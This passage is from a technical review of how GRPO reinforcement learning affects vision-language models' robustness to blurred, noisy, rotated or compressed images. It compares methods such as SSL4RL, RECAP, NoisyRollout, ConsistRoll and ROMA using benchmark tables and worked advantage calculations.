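Solving for $k$ lowers 63.0% to 50.7% and 61.8% to 49.1%, so the drop grows from 1.2 points to 1.6. Guessing therefore masks a quarter of the loss, which is far too little to explain the gap. The options can also help in other ways. For example, a model that can only partly read a blurred 0.85 may still pick it out if the alternatives are 0.2, 0.4 and 3.

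It is harder to judge how much the questions depend on the image. InternVL3.5-8B scored 43.7% on clean images, 44.1% under mild corruption and 43.6% under severe corruption, which suggests that it uses little information from even the clean images. Unlike Saxena and colleagues, Cui, Yang and Zhu did not test models without images, so their baselines may have stayed steady partly because a model can answer some of the questions from the text alone.

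The GRPO-only baselines may also have trained on corrupted images. The paper describes only one training set, in which every clean image comes with a corrupted copy, usually a mildly corrupted one. If the baselines trained on those copies, their training covered all eight types of corruption in the test.

### Training on puzzles made from the image

The strongest evidence against a general link between reinforcement learning and fragility comes from Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SSL4RL*. They ran GRPO without human-written questions, instead altering images, asking the model about the alterations, and rewarding correct answers. In the rotation task, the model sees an image and a rotated copy and must say whether the copy was turned 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the position task, it sees a patch cut from an image and must say which quarter the patch came from. The jigsaw task asks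 for the original order of shuffled pieces, and the contrastive task asks whether two altered pictures come from the same original.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on each task separately and tested the resulting models on MMBench. In the weak test, colour changes, greyscale conversion, Gaussian blur and a horizontal flip each had a 50% chance of being applied to an image. The strong test added cropping, which could cut an image down to 8% of its area. The table shows accuracy in percent.

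| Model | Clean | Weak alteration | Strong alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0 | 66.8 | 59.6 |
| Rotation | 80.4 | 72.1 | 63.4 |
| Position | 80.1 | 71.7 | 64.4 |
| Jigsaw | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.0 |
| Contrastive | 69.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

Three of the four trained models beat the original on altered images, which Guo and colleagues describe as superior robustness. But the rotation model lost 17.0 points of accuracy under strong alteration, while the original lost 13.4. The rotation model's lead over the original shrank from 7.4 points on clean images to 5.3 and then 3.8 as the alteration grew stronger. The pattern is the same as in the ROMA comparison, except that the rotation model kept about half its gain under the strongest alteration, while Qwen3-VL-8B kept between a seventh and a third.

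Some of that loss is unrelated to image damage, because flips and greyscale can change or remove the correct answer. The gains also need careful interpretation, because the position model in the table trained on about 4,000 samples from MMBench, the benchmark used to test it, though without the correct answers. A large part of the gain came from one category, questions about social, physical and natural relations. The original model scored 41.5% there on clean images and 45.1% on weakly altered ones, so its low score was not due to trouble seeing the images clearly. Rotation training raised the clean score to 80.5%.

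A second test produced a clearer reversal. It used a public benchmark built from 3,000 photos, with a range of corruptions applied at five severities. Guo and colleagues report results for the position model on ten corruption types, or 50 settings in all. The trained model beat the original in 47 of them. In the other three, all mild or moderate changes in colour saturation, it trailed by at most 0.16 points. Its average lead across the ten types grew from 0.6 points at the lowest severity to 2.5 at the highest, where it led by 5.4 points for contrast, 4.3 for defocus blur, 4.1 for JPEG compression and 3.5 for elastic distortion.

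So on these photos the gain from training grew as the damage increased, whereas for Qwen3-VL-8B it nearly disappeared. The table has no scores on clean images, so the drop from clean accuracy can't be calculated, but the original model must have lost more accuracy than the trained one between the mildest and strongest settings. The results also cast doubt on the idea that JPEG compression is harmless, since the original model scored 50.2% at the mildest JPEG setting, compared with 68.5% at the mildest change in brightness.

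One likely reason for the difference is that a model cannot solve these puzzles from the text. A question about a geometry diagram often includes half the facts in words, but the text of a rotation puzzle gives no clue to the angle. Some training images were also altered. In the position task, the patch could be in greyscale or have altered colours, so the model had to match image content despite a change in appearance.

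Training on altered images did not by itself make the model more robust. The model trained on the contrastive task saw blur, greyscale and colour changes, yet it scored below the original in every condition, by 3.7 points on clean images and 8.4 under strong alteration. The task was very easy, and the model earned the full reward within about 50 epochs. Guo and colleagues suspect that it learned superficial similarities between pictures instead of their content. When they made the training alterations much stronger, clean accuracy on MMBench rose from 69.3% to 77.9%, but their robustness tables cover only the weaker version.

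This counter-case has limits. The robustness tests used only the 3-billion-parameter model. The same four tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's clean MMBench accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Guo and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the correct answers to MMBench questions. It reached 84.9% on held-out questions, against 72.6% for the original. The robustness tables omit this model, which would be the natural comparison for the ROMA result.

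### Rewards that check only the final answer

The usual explanation for fragility is that GRPO rewards only the final answer, so every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. On the blurred chart, one rollout might read 0.85 correctly off the axis, while another misreads it as 0.65 and still reaches the right option by luck. Both get the same reward, so training makes the misreading more probable along with the rest of that rollout.

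Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, looked for the moments in a rollout where the image matters. They measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one, and added up the share that goes to the image. They call a sudden rise in this share a visual revisit:

$$z_t = \frac{\max(0,\ a_t - b_t)}{b_t + \epsilon}$$

Here $a_t$ is the share of attention that token $t$ gives to the image, $b_t$ is the average of that share over the previous 16 tokens, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the previous 16 tokens gave the image 4% of their attention on average and the current one gives it 10%, the revisit score is 1.5.

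They then intervened at these moments in three models on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and invented details. Blocking attention to the image at the revisit peaks lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 points at random other positions. In rollouts that had gone wrong, boosting attention to the image where a revisit should have come raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while boosting it at random positions lowered accuracy by 0.6. This is good evidence that correct answers depend on returning to the image at particular points, which GRPO's single score does not identify.

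RECAP passes more of the final reward back through the revisit points to earlier steps. It uses the same images, rewards and number of rollouts as GRPO. On clean HallusionBench images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.1% before reinforcement learning, 62.8% with GRPO and 66.6% with RECAP. RECAP's gain over GRPO came mostly from answers longer than 100 tokens. On questions that need 30 tokens or fewer, the two methods were within 0.3 points of each other. This is consistent with the explanation that long reasoning drifts away from the picture.

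Kang and colleagues also tested both versions on damaged images. The table shows percent accuracy on HallusionBench at the strongest setting of each alteration.

| Image | GRPO | RECAP | RECAP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.8 | 66.6 | 3.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 53.4 | 58.5 | 5.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 53.9 | 57.0 | 3.1 |
| 30% of patches replaced with grey | 52.1 | 59.0 | 6.9 |
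| Unrelated icon in one corner | 58.9 | 63.2 | 4.3 |

If the single final score were the main cause of fragility, a method that corrects it should lose fewer points than GRPO. RECAP loses fewer under noise (8.1 points against 9.4) and with missing patches (7.6 against 10.7), but more under JPEG compression (9.6 against 8.9). In Kang and colleagues' table, RECAP's lead over GRPO is widest under the heaviest patch removal and narrows under JPEG compression, although they write that it narrows slightly under the heaviest patch removal.

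Looking again may help only when the needed detail is still in the image. Missing patches leave 70% of the picture intact, and noise leaves outlines in place. JPEG compression at quality 10 discards fine detail everywhere, so a second look would not recover it. Kang and colleagues did not test this. The table has no row for the model before GRPO, so it cannot show whether GRPO widened the drop.

### A vision encoder that does not learn

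Liu and colleagues, who froze the vision encoder, argue more generally that researchers have carried reinforcement learning over from text-only models without allowing for imperfect perception. If the encoder and projector are frozen, a blurred chart produces the same visual tokens before and after training, so GRPO can change only how the language model uses them.

This would explain why the trained model loses its gain but does no worse than the original. If the tokens no longer distinguish 0.85 from 0.65, better reasoning cannot recover the difference, and both models fail on the same questions.

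It cannot be the whole explanation, because the language model sometimes fails to use information that is still present in the encoder's output, as Chandhok and colleagues found with BLIP-2. That result concerns large objects, though, and may not hold for small print. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a frozen encoder and once without, and compare the two on blurred text.

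### Reasoning that leans on text

Another proposed cause is that a model relies more on its own words and less on the image as its reasoning grows longer. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, found that reasoning helps with logic and hard problems but can gradually impair perception. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective, which it says favours plausible language over answers grounded in the image. Neither claim measures how blur or compression affects a trained model.

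Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed tests of this idea in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, and they too changed only the text, not the images. They tested five reasoning-tuned models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including Vision-R1 and Video-R1, on five sets of questions, mostly about how objects are arranged in a scene.

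The extra training had not reliably helped on these questions, even with normal prompts. The five models beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B in only 8 of the 25 pairings of model and question set. On spatial questions that need several steps, all five scored 3 to 11 points below it. Reinforcement learning had taught them to reason at length, which often did not help on simple questions about what is where.

Zhao and colleagues then pre-filled each model's reasoning with an empty thought so that it answered immediately. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 pairings, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. If reasoning steadily drew the model's attention away from the image, answering immediately should have helped more often. One model, ViGoRL-Spatial, improved on all five sets, so the effect may be real for some training recipes. The questions are also fairly simple, and the drift may appear only in longer chains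 of reasoning.

The models were much more vulnerable to misleading text. In one test, the question came with a false caption, such as a statement that an object faces the camera when it does not. In the other, the model had to continue reasoning that began with a false statement. Both lowered accuracy substantially. In the second test, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker gave the correct option a probability close to zero. Adding "but I think" after the false statement restored much of that probability, so the models still had the information they needed. Adding an "I'm not sure" option mostly lowered accuracy further, and the models seldom chose it.

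The link to corrupted images is a plausible inference. If a model misreads a blurred label as 0.65 in its first sentence, the rest of its reasoning builds on that value. *MIRA* (2026) similarly argues that errors in complex visual reasoning often begin with a misperception that later steps inherit. Its training data include deliberately misleading image descriptions, meant to make the model go back and check. False captions alone cannot establish how often blur leads to such inherited errors, because a clean image contains evidence against a false caption and blur removes that evidence.

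The results for commercial models suggest that reinforcement learning does not necessarily cause this weakness. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and two Gemini models lost less accuracy to the misleading text than the open models did, and their reasoning agreed with their final answers more often. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to current open-source training recipes.

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 questions about spatial relations and counting. As training went on, the model spread its probability over fewer options, whether or not the prompt was misleading. In one run, 40% of the questions came with an added caption or an added start to the model's reasoning. Half of these additions were true and half false, so that the model could not learn to distrust them all. Accuracy with false captions then came close to normal, but accuracy after a false start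 to the reasoning improved less, although the model had trained on both. They suspect that models weigh a caption as outside information but continue from words in their own reasoning.

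## Sampling answers from altered images: NoisyRollout and ConsistRoll

One way to make reasoning-tuned models more robust is to show them altered images during reinforcement learning. In NoisyRollout and ConsistRoll, the model answers each question several times from the original image and several times from an altered copy. GRPO then compares all of the answers as one group. Both methods raised average accuracy on ordinary test images, usually by about two points or less over plain GRPO. Neither team tested its models on blurred, compressed or shrunken images, so the gains are weak evidence of robustness to such damage.

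### Clean and noisy answers in one group

NoisyRollout (Liu et al., NeurIPS 2025) copies each training image and adds Gaussian noise to the copy, changing every pixel by a random amount so that the image looks grainy. In the main experiments, the model samples six answers from the clean image and six from the noisy one. The GRPO baseline also samples 12 answers, all from the clean image.

All the rollouts share one mean and one standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a chart question four times from the clean chart and four times from a noisy copy, and gets all four clean rollouts right but only one of the noisy ones. GRPO on the clean rollouts alone would give each an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question. In the pooled group, the mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each of the five correct rollouts gets an advantage of (1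 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77, and each of the three wrong ones gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29, so the model can learn from the question.

Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, split this advantage into two parts. With equal numbers of clean and noisy rollouts, a clean rollout with reward $r_i$ gets

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r_{\text{clean}}}{s} + \frac{\bar r_{\text{clean}} - \bar r_{\text{noisy}}}{2s}$$

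where $\bar r_{\text{clean}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{noisy}}$ are the mean rewards of the two halves and $s$ is the standard deviation of the whole group. A noisy rollout gets the same formula with its own half's mean in the first term and a minus sign before the second. In the example, the first term is zero for every clean rollout, so the whole +0.77 comes from the second, which measures how much the noise hurt.

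The update then computes both probabilities in GRPO's ratio from the clean image, even for rollouts sampled from the noisy one. If the model misreads 0.85 as 0.65 in a noisy rollout and gets the answer wrong, training makes that text less probable given the clean chart. The update doesn't directly train the model to respond to noisy charts, but the model may still get better at it because the same weights handle both images.

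If the model would write "0.65" with a probability of 1% from the clean chart and 40% from the noisy one, the noisy rollouts contain it 40 times as often as rollouts from the clean chart would, and the objective does not correct for the difference. GRPO's clipping does not correct for it either, because the probability ratio starts at 1 however unlikely the text is.

To limit the mismatch, Liu and colleagues fade the noise during training. At training step $t$ its strength is

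$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)/t_{\max}}}\right)$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the starting strength $\alpha_0$ is 500 steps of added noise, the run lasts $t_{\max}$ = 60 training steps, the midpoint $m$ is 40 and the steepness $k$ is 30. The strength is still 497 at training step 30 and 440 at step 36, then falls to 250 at step 40, 60 at step 44 and 3 at step 50. For the last ten steps, the noisy images are practically clean, so the method has become plain GRPO.

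### Results on ordinary images

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams from the Geometry3K dataset. They tested it on Geometry3K's test questions and on five other benchmarks, four in mathematics plus HallusionBench. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | NoisyRollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.2 | 50.8 | 53.2 |
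| MathVision | 25.0 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| MathVista | 67.5 | 70.5 | 72.6 |
| WeMath | 63.1 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| HallusionBench | 64.6 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| Average of the five | 53.3 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Geometry3K test questions | 39.4 | 51.4 | 54.9 |

The two-point lead over GRPO on the outside tests slightly overstates the usual advantage. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four random orderings of the training data and found leads of 2.0, 1.3, 1.8 and 1.2 points, so the headline result came from the run with the largest lead. The GRPO averages varied only from 57.0% to 57.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

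Sampling more answers does not explain NoisyRollout's advantage either. GRPO reached 57.5% with 16 answers per question and 57.3% with 20, while NoisyRollout reached 58.3% with eight. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, helped GRPO much less than the noisy images did.

The lead is smaller for the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, averaging 0.8 points over the same five tests after training on Geometry3K and 0.9 after training on a broader set of school mathematics. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because Alibaba had already trained the larger model with reinforcement learning. If so, the gain should also be smaller when starting from a newer model such as Qwen3-VL.

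The HallusionBench result also depends on the prompt. Before training, the model scored 71.2% when asked to answer directly and 64.6% when told to reason first. NoisyRollout scored 72.1% with the reasoning prompt, so most of its gain recovers accuracy the model had lost by reasoning first.

### Where the gain comes from

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. A correct answer from a noisy image may contain sturdier reasoning, and the difference in reward between clean and noisy rollouts may teach the model which visual readings are wrong. One of their runs partly tests the second explanation, because all 12 rollouts came from noisy images and there were no clean ones for comparison. Averaged over the outside tests and Geometry3K, that run scored 57.8%, against 56.3% for GRPO and 58.5% for the run that mixed clean and noisy images equally, so about two thirds of the gain remained without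 any contrast between the two.

Experiments by Jerge and colleagues support this conclusion. They kept NoisyRollout's training setup but left the images unchanged and added noise to the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. The noise directly affects only the choice of the answer's first word, and the model then continues normally from that word. This raised the average score on five outside tests by up to 1.5 points over GRPO. They also tried noise in matched opposite pairs and noise steered in a learned direction, and concluded that independent random variety among the rollouts is what helps.

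If changing the first word can produce most of a gain this large, a model may score higher on clean tests without having learned to cope with poor images. However, Jerge and colleagues' strongest result comes from a single training run, and image noise gave a larger average gain in their comparison. They also found that image noise made the model worse on hallucination tests, whereas Liu and colleagues report a 2.3-point gain over GRPO on HallusionBench.

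### Fading, and the variants that failed

When Liu and colleagues kept the noise at full strength throughout training, accuracy on the Geometry3K test questions fell sharply around step 45 and ended at 43.9%, compared with 51.4% for plain GRPO. Average accuracy on the outside tests was still 58.0%, so the drop was much worse on the kind of question the model had trained on.

Two other fading schedules also beat GRPO, but by less than a point on average. One cuts the noise to an eighth of its starting strength by the middle of the run. The other's formula, as printed, would leave the noise at 98% of its starting strength on the last step. That is probably a misprint, because such a run should have collapsed like the one without fading.

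Cropping and rotating the images made training diverge, as did choosing at random among cropping, rotation and noise. Liu and colleagues attribute this to lost information, which repeatedly left the altered rollouts with zero reward. If all the clean rollouts are right and all the altered ones wrong, every clean rollout gets an advantage of +1 and every altered one −1. The advantages then depend only on which image an answer came from, not on which reasoning was better. Too much noise has the same effect, and training also diverged when the noise started at 600 steps.

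Subtracting 0.1 from the reward of every noisy rollout, which was meant to sharpen the contrast with clean ones, also quickly made training diverge. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a small penalty can have a large effect. If all 12 rollouts are right, the rewards are 1 for the clean half and 0.9 for the noisy half, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The advantages are then +1 and −1. If all 12 are wrong, the advantages are the same, so training reinforces wrong answers because they came from the clean image. Liu and colleagues found that the model learned to tell clean rollouts from noisy ones instead of getting better at seeing or reasoning.

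The failed variant most relevant to robustness updates the model using the image each rollout was sampled from, whether clean or noisy. It gave no meaningful gain over GRPO, and Liu and colleagues think it reduces to ordinary data augmentation, in which altered images are extra training examples. But they judged it by its accuracy on ordinary images. Because this variant directly trains the model to answer from noisy images, it may have improved accuracy on damaged ones.

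Liu and colleagues never tested any version on corrupted images. They describe NoisyRollout as making reasoning more robust, but their "out-of-domain" tests pair questions unlike the geometry problems used in training with the tests' ordinary images. The results therefore show that the model generalises to new questions, but not that its accuracy drops less than GRPO's under blur or JPEG compression. Noise would also be imperfect preparation for those corruptions, since it adds false detail to an image, whereas blur removes real detail.

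### ConsistRoll's bonus for matching correct answers

ConsistRoll, which *Consistency as Inductive Bias* introduced in June 2026, also pools the rollouts from two views of an image. The altered view is a rotated copy, and the method differs from NoisyRollout in two ways. It updates the model on each rollout's own view, so an answer written from the rotated picture changes what the model writes from the rotated picture. It also pairs the rollouts, the first from the original with the first from the rotated copy and so on, and adds a bonus when both members of a pair are right and give the same answer. The reward for rollout $i$ from view $v$ is

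$$r_{v,i} = c_{v,i} + \lambda\, b_i$$

where $c_{v,i}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $b_i$ is 1 if the pair earns the bonus and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 by default.

Take the earlier example again, with rotation in place of noise. All four original rollouts are right and one of the four rotated ones is, so one pair is fully right. Both of its members get a reward of 1.5. The other three originals get 1, and the three wrong rotated rollouts get 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.612, which gives these advantages:

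| Rollouts | Pooled group without bonus | With a bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully correct pair | +0.77 | +1.22 |
| The other three original rollouts | +0.77 | +0.41 |
| The three wrong rotated rollouts | −1.29 | −1.22 |

The model samples the two views independently, so which original is paired with the successful rotated rollout is a matter of luck. That original gets three times the advantage of the other three even if all four contain the same reasoning. Over many questions this luck averages out, and the lasting effect is easier to see in the expected reward. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the model's chances of answering correctly from the original and the rotated view, and if any two correct answers agree, the expected reward is

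$$J = \frac{p_0 + p_1}{2} + \lambda\, p_0\, p_1$$

$J$ increases at a rate of $\tfrac12 + \lambda p_0$ as $p_1$ rises, and at a rate of $\tfrac12 + \lambda p_1$ as $p_0$ rises. With $p_0 = 1$, $p_1 = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the rates are 1.0 for the rotated view and 0.625 for the original. Without the bonus, both would be 0.5. So the bonus puts the most weight on the view where the model is weaker, provided it does well on the other one. GRPO's normalisation and clipping change the size of the updates, so these rates are only a guide to the direction of training.

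The bonus does not help with questions on which every rollout gets the same result. If all eight are right, each gets 1.5 and the advantages are zero, and if all are wrong, none gets the bonus. Only pooling the two views, as in NoisyRollout, can help with such questions.

The bonus depends on correct answers because a model could agree with itself across views without being right. If agreement alone were rewarded, a model that answered "36 degrees" to every question would earn the full agreement reward while getting almost everything wrong. ConsistRoll gives a pair that shares a wrong answer neither the correctness reward nor the bonus. $J$ also rises whenever $p_0$ or $p_1$ rises, so it is highest when the model is always right on both views.

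This argument covers wrong answers, but a correct guess still counts as correct. On a question with four options, two blind guesses are both right one time in 16, and the pair then earns the bonus. The separate check for agreement adds almost nothing, because two correct answers normally agree. It matters only when the answer checker accepts several forms of the same answer. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training models to work with very large images, reimplements ConsistRoll without this check and gives the bonus to any pair of correct answers.

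An ablation that removed the correctness requirement supports keeping it. When any matching pair earned the bonus, right or wrong, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 55.2% overall, barely above GRPO's 54.9%. The full method reached 57.5%.

### ConsistRoll's results

ConsistRoll uses 8,082 mathematics and logic problems for training, with only four rollouts per question, two from each view. The table shows average scores in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column shows a variant that uses a noisy copy of the image instead of a rotated one.

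| Group of tests | Before training | GRPO | ConsistRoll, rotation | ConsistRoll, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | 50.3 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| General understanding | 71.8 | 67.8 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Hallucination | 45.0 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 45.2 |

ConsistRoll's largest gain over GRPO was 4.5 points on the general-understanding average, but GRPO had lowered that average by 4.0 points, so ConsistRoll finished only 0.5 points above the untrained model. Four of the seven scores in the average come from one test of open-ended questions, LLaVA-in-the-Wild, which contributes an overall score and three component scores. Those four account for about 95% of the gain. On the other three tests, ConsistRoll's scores differed from GRPO's by −0.2, 0 and +1.8 points.

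The mathematics gain of 2.2 points is spread more widely, with a gain of 3.8 points on LogicVista, a test of visual logic. But a third of it comes from a test on which the 7-billion-parameter models' scores change in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests that the test has about 30 questions and that ConsistRoll leads by two. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average on mathematics and logic rose only from 43.1% to 43.5%.

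The bonus seems to matter more than the rotated images. With paired views and no bonus, the overall average rose by 0.4 points over GRPO, close to what Liu and colleagues found when they updated each rollout on its own image. Adding a bonus of 0.1 to 1.0 increased the gain to between 1.0 and 2.5 points. The default of 0.5 gave the best result, but its lead of about a point over neighbouring values may be partly luck. The comparison used the same tests as the main results.

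The noise variant comes closest to the corruptions that damage real photos. It beat GRPO on mathematics and general understanding but scored 1.1 points lower on hallucination. Jerge and colleagues saw a similar loss with image noise in a different training setup.

ConsistRoll also measured how consistently the models answer when an image changes. It tested them on 754 geometry questions, each with the original diagram and with a rotated one, and counted the questions that a model got right with only one of the two diagrams.

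| Model | Right only on the original | Right only on the rotated copy | Net loss from rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before training | 78 | 57 | 2.8 points |
| After GRPO | 65 | 55 | 1.3 points |
| After ConsistRoll | 43 | 51 | −1.1 points |

ConsistRoll made the answers steadier, and its accuracy was slightly higher on the rotated diagrams than on the originals. But rotation had lowered the untrained model's accuracy by less than 3 points, far less than strong blur or warping do on other tests. ConsistRoll had also trained on rotated images, so this test doesn't show how it handles unfamiliar alterations. Plain GRPO trained only on unaltered images and still halved the drop, so in this case reinforcement learning made the model steadier even without altered images.

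### Why rotation worked here and failed in NoisyRollout

In *Vision Matters*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on images rotated by small angles, such as 15 degrees in either direction. Average accuracy was 53.3%, the same as without rotation, so rotation does not always make GRPO training unstable.

One likely reason for the difference is that the two methods update the model on different images. Suppose the model is given a rotated triangle, writes "the vertical side AB is 5 cm long", and reaches the right answer. ConsistRoll makes that sentence more probable for the rotated triangle, where it is true, whereas NoisyRollout would make it more probable for the original triangle, where AB slopes. Noise rarely causes this kind of contradiction because it doesn't move anything in the image.

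ConsistRoll also avoids pairing images for questions that rotation could spoil, which it identifies by words such as "left", "top" or "clockwise". It keeps about 7,000 of the 8,082 questions for paired training and uses ordinary GRPO for the others. The angle may matter as well. ConsistRoll describes suitable rotations only as moderate, whereas Liu and colleagues report that theirs destroyed critical information, which could happen if corners of a diagram fell outside the frame. Neither team tested the same rotation with both kinds of update, so it is unknown how much each of these reasons matters.

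Success with rotation does not carry over to blur or low resolution. Rotation leaves the strokes of a small chart label largely intact, so a model can learn to read the label at an angle, whereas strong blur removes the strokes. A strongly blurred image still meets ConsistRoll's formal requirement that both views have the same correct answer, but it no longer contains the evidence for that answer.

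The bonus could then do harm. If the model reads the clean label and guesses the blurred one correctly, the guess receives 1.5, the highest reward in the group. This is an example of what ROMA calls reward poisoning. ConsistRoll acknowledges part of this limit, warning that altered views may change the meaning of text-heavy images and of questions that require fine counting. These are also among the tasks where lost detail matters most.

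### Training only on altered images

*Vision Matters*, published in June 2025, also covers simpler uses of altered images that don't involve pairing views. Li and colleagues started by observing that models may describe pictures well and then fail to use what they saw. When given captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.5% on MathVision, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.4% with the actual pictures. On the other three tests, the model with the pictures did better, by up to 9 points, so the observation is less general than the MathVision result suggests.

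They then altered each training image in one of three ways, chosen at random: placing an unrelated picture beside it, blending one in at 5% to 20% strength, or rotating it slightly. They used the altered images in three kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct answers, and in preference training, it learns to favour a correct answer over a wrong one. The third was GRPO, in which all five rollouts for a question came from the same altered image, so they were not compared with rollouts from the original.

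The altered images raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 0.4 to 1.6 points, for every combination of five training sets and three kinds of training. With GRPO, the gain was 0.5 to 1.1 points. The paper's introduction gives the typical gain as about 2 percentage points, but the percentages in its results are relative to the baseline score. Like Liu and colleagues, Li and colleagues tested on ordinary images.

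Their most useful result for blurred and low-resolution images comes from the alterations they rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry questions with images they had heavily damaged, and again tested it on ordinary images. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Supervised | Preference | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.3 |
| Heavy Gaussian noise | 49.6 | 50.1 | 53.9 |
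| Heavy Gaussian blur | 47.4 | 40.4 | 52.3 |
| Half of the image cropped away | 50.1 | 47.7 | 52.3 |

Training on heavily blurred images lowered accuracy on clean images by 10.7 points in preference training, 2.8 in supervised fine-tuning and only 1.0 in GRPO. Li and colleagues did not investigate the difference, but the source of the answers may explain it. For supervised and preference training, they collected the answers in advance, apparently from the undamaged images, and trained the model to produce them from the blurred ones. This can teach a model to state measurements that aren't legible in the image. In GRPO, the model generates its answers from the blurred image, and questions on which every rollout fails drop out of training.

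## Replaying clean-image answers against corrupted images: ROMA

NoisyRollout samples answers from noisy images and then updates the model as if it had seen clean ones. ROMA instead has the model answer only from the clean image, then measures how probable each word of those answers would be if the model were looking at a corrupted copy. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning Against Visual Degradation* (Rui Liu, Yu et al., 2026) aimed the method at blur, compression artefacts and low-resolution scans. On corrupted images, a Qwen3-VL-8B trained with ROMA scored a little over two points higher than the same model trained with plain GRPO, and its score on clean images was almost as high as that model's.

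### One training update

For the chart whose axis label reads 0.85, the model samples a group of rollouts from the clean image, a program checks the answers, and each rollout gets an advantage, as in ordinary GRPO. ROMA then makes $K = 3$ corrupted copies of the chart. For each copy, it feeds the model the corrupted chart, the question and a finished rollout, and computes the probability of every word in the rollout. This is teacher forcing, so the model generates no new text from corrupted images and receives no reward on them.

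Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a word when it sees the clean chart, and $q_k$ the probability it gives the same word when it sees corrupted copy $k$. (In these formulas $q$ is a probability and no longer the question.) The invariance penalty for one word is

$$d_k = p\,(\log p - \log q_k)$$

Suppose the model gives "0.85" a probability of 0.9 on the clean chart, 0.88 on a JPEG copy, 0.8 on a noisy copy and 0.6 on a blurred one. The penalties for the three copies are 0.020, 0.106 and 0.365. ROMA applies only the largest penalty, here the one for the blurred copy, so the update targets the corruption that affects the model most.

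A mask then removes every rollout that reached a wrong answer. Without it, the penalty would train the model to repeat its mistakes on damaged images as faithfully as its correct answers. With $m_i = 1$ for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, and $k^*$ for the most divergent view, the whole penalty is

$$L_{\text{inv}} \propto \sum_i m_i \sum_t p_{i,t}\left(\log p_{i,t} - \log q_{i,t,k^*}\right)$$

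Training holds $p$ fixed here, so the penalty can change the corrupted-image probability but cannot directly drag the clean one down to meet it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found a risk in regularising this way, which they call policy collapse. One way for a model to give steady answers across views is to depend less on the image, and a penalty for disagreement does nothing to discourage that. So ROMA adds a second term that brings the reward back in. It has the same clipped form as GRPO's own term, but the probability on top of the ratio comes from a corrupted view:

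$$\tilde C_{i,t} = \min\left(\tilde\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\tilde\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\right),\qquad \tilde\rho_{i,t} = \frac{q_{i,t}}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}$$

Here $p^{\text{old}}$ is the probability the model gave the word when it wrote it from the clean image. The advantage $\hat A_i$ is also the clean one, so no corrupted image affects which answers count as good. The full objective, which training maximises, is

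$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.10\,\tilde{\mathcal{J}} - 0.10\,L_{\text{inv}}$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{J}}$ is the average of the terms $\tilde C_{i,t}$ and $\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}$ is the ordinary objective on clean images.

### The 2020 method behind the penalty

The idea of penalising a model for behaving differently on an altered image is older than reasoning-tuned models. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used it in DrAC, a method for agents that learn to play video games from the pixels on the screen. DrAC trains with PPO, the older algorithm that also trains a value network, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given screen. It adds two penalties:

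$$G_\pi = D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(a\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(a\mid f(s))\right),\qquad G_V = \left(V(s) - V(f(s))\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the screen, $f(s)$ is an altered copy of it, $a$ is an action and $V$ is the value network. The first penalty encourages the agent to choose the same action on both screens, and the second encourages it to predict the same reward. DrAC multiplies the sum of the penalties by 0.1 and subtracts the result from the PPO objective. Raileanu and colleagues picked 0.1 from six candidate weights, and ROMA uses the same value. To keep training stable, DrAC computes gradients only through the altered screen, much as ROMA holds $p$ fixed.

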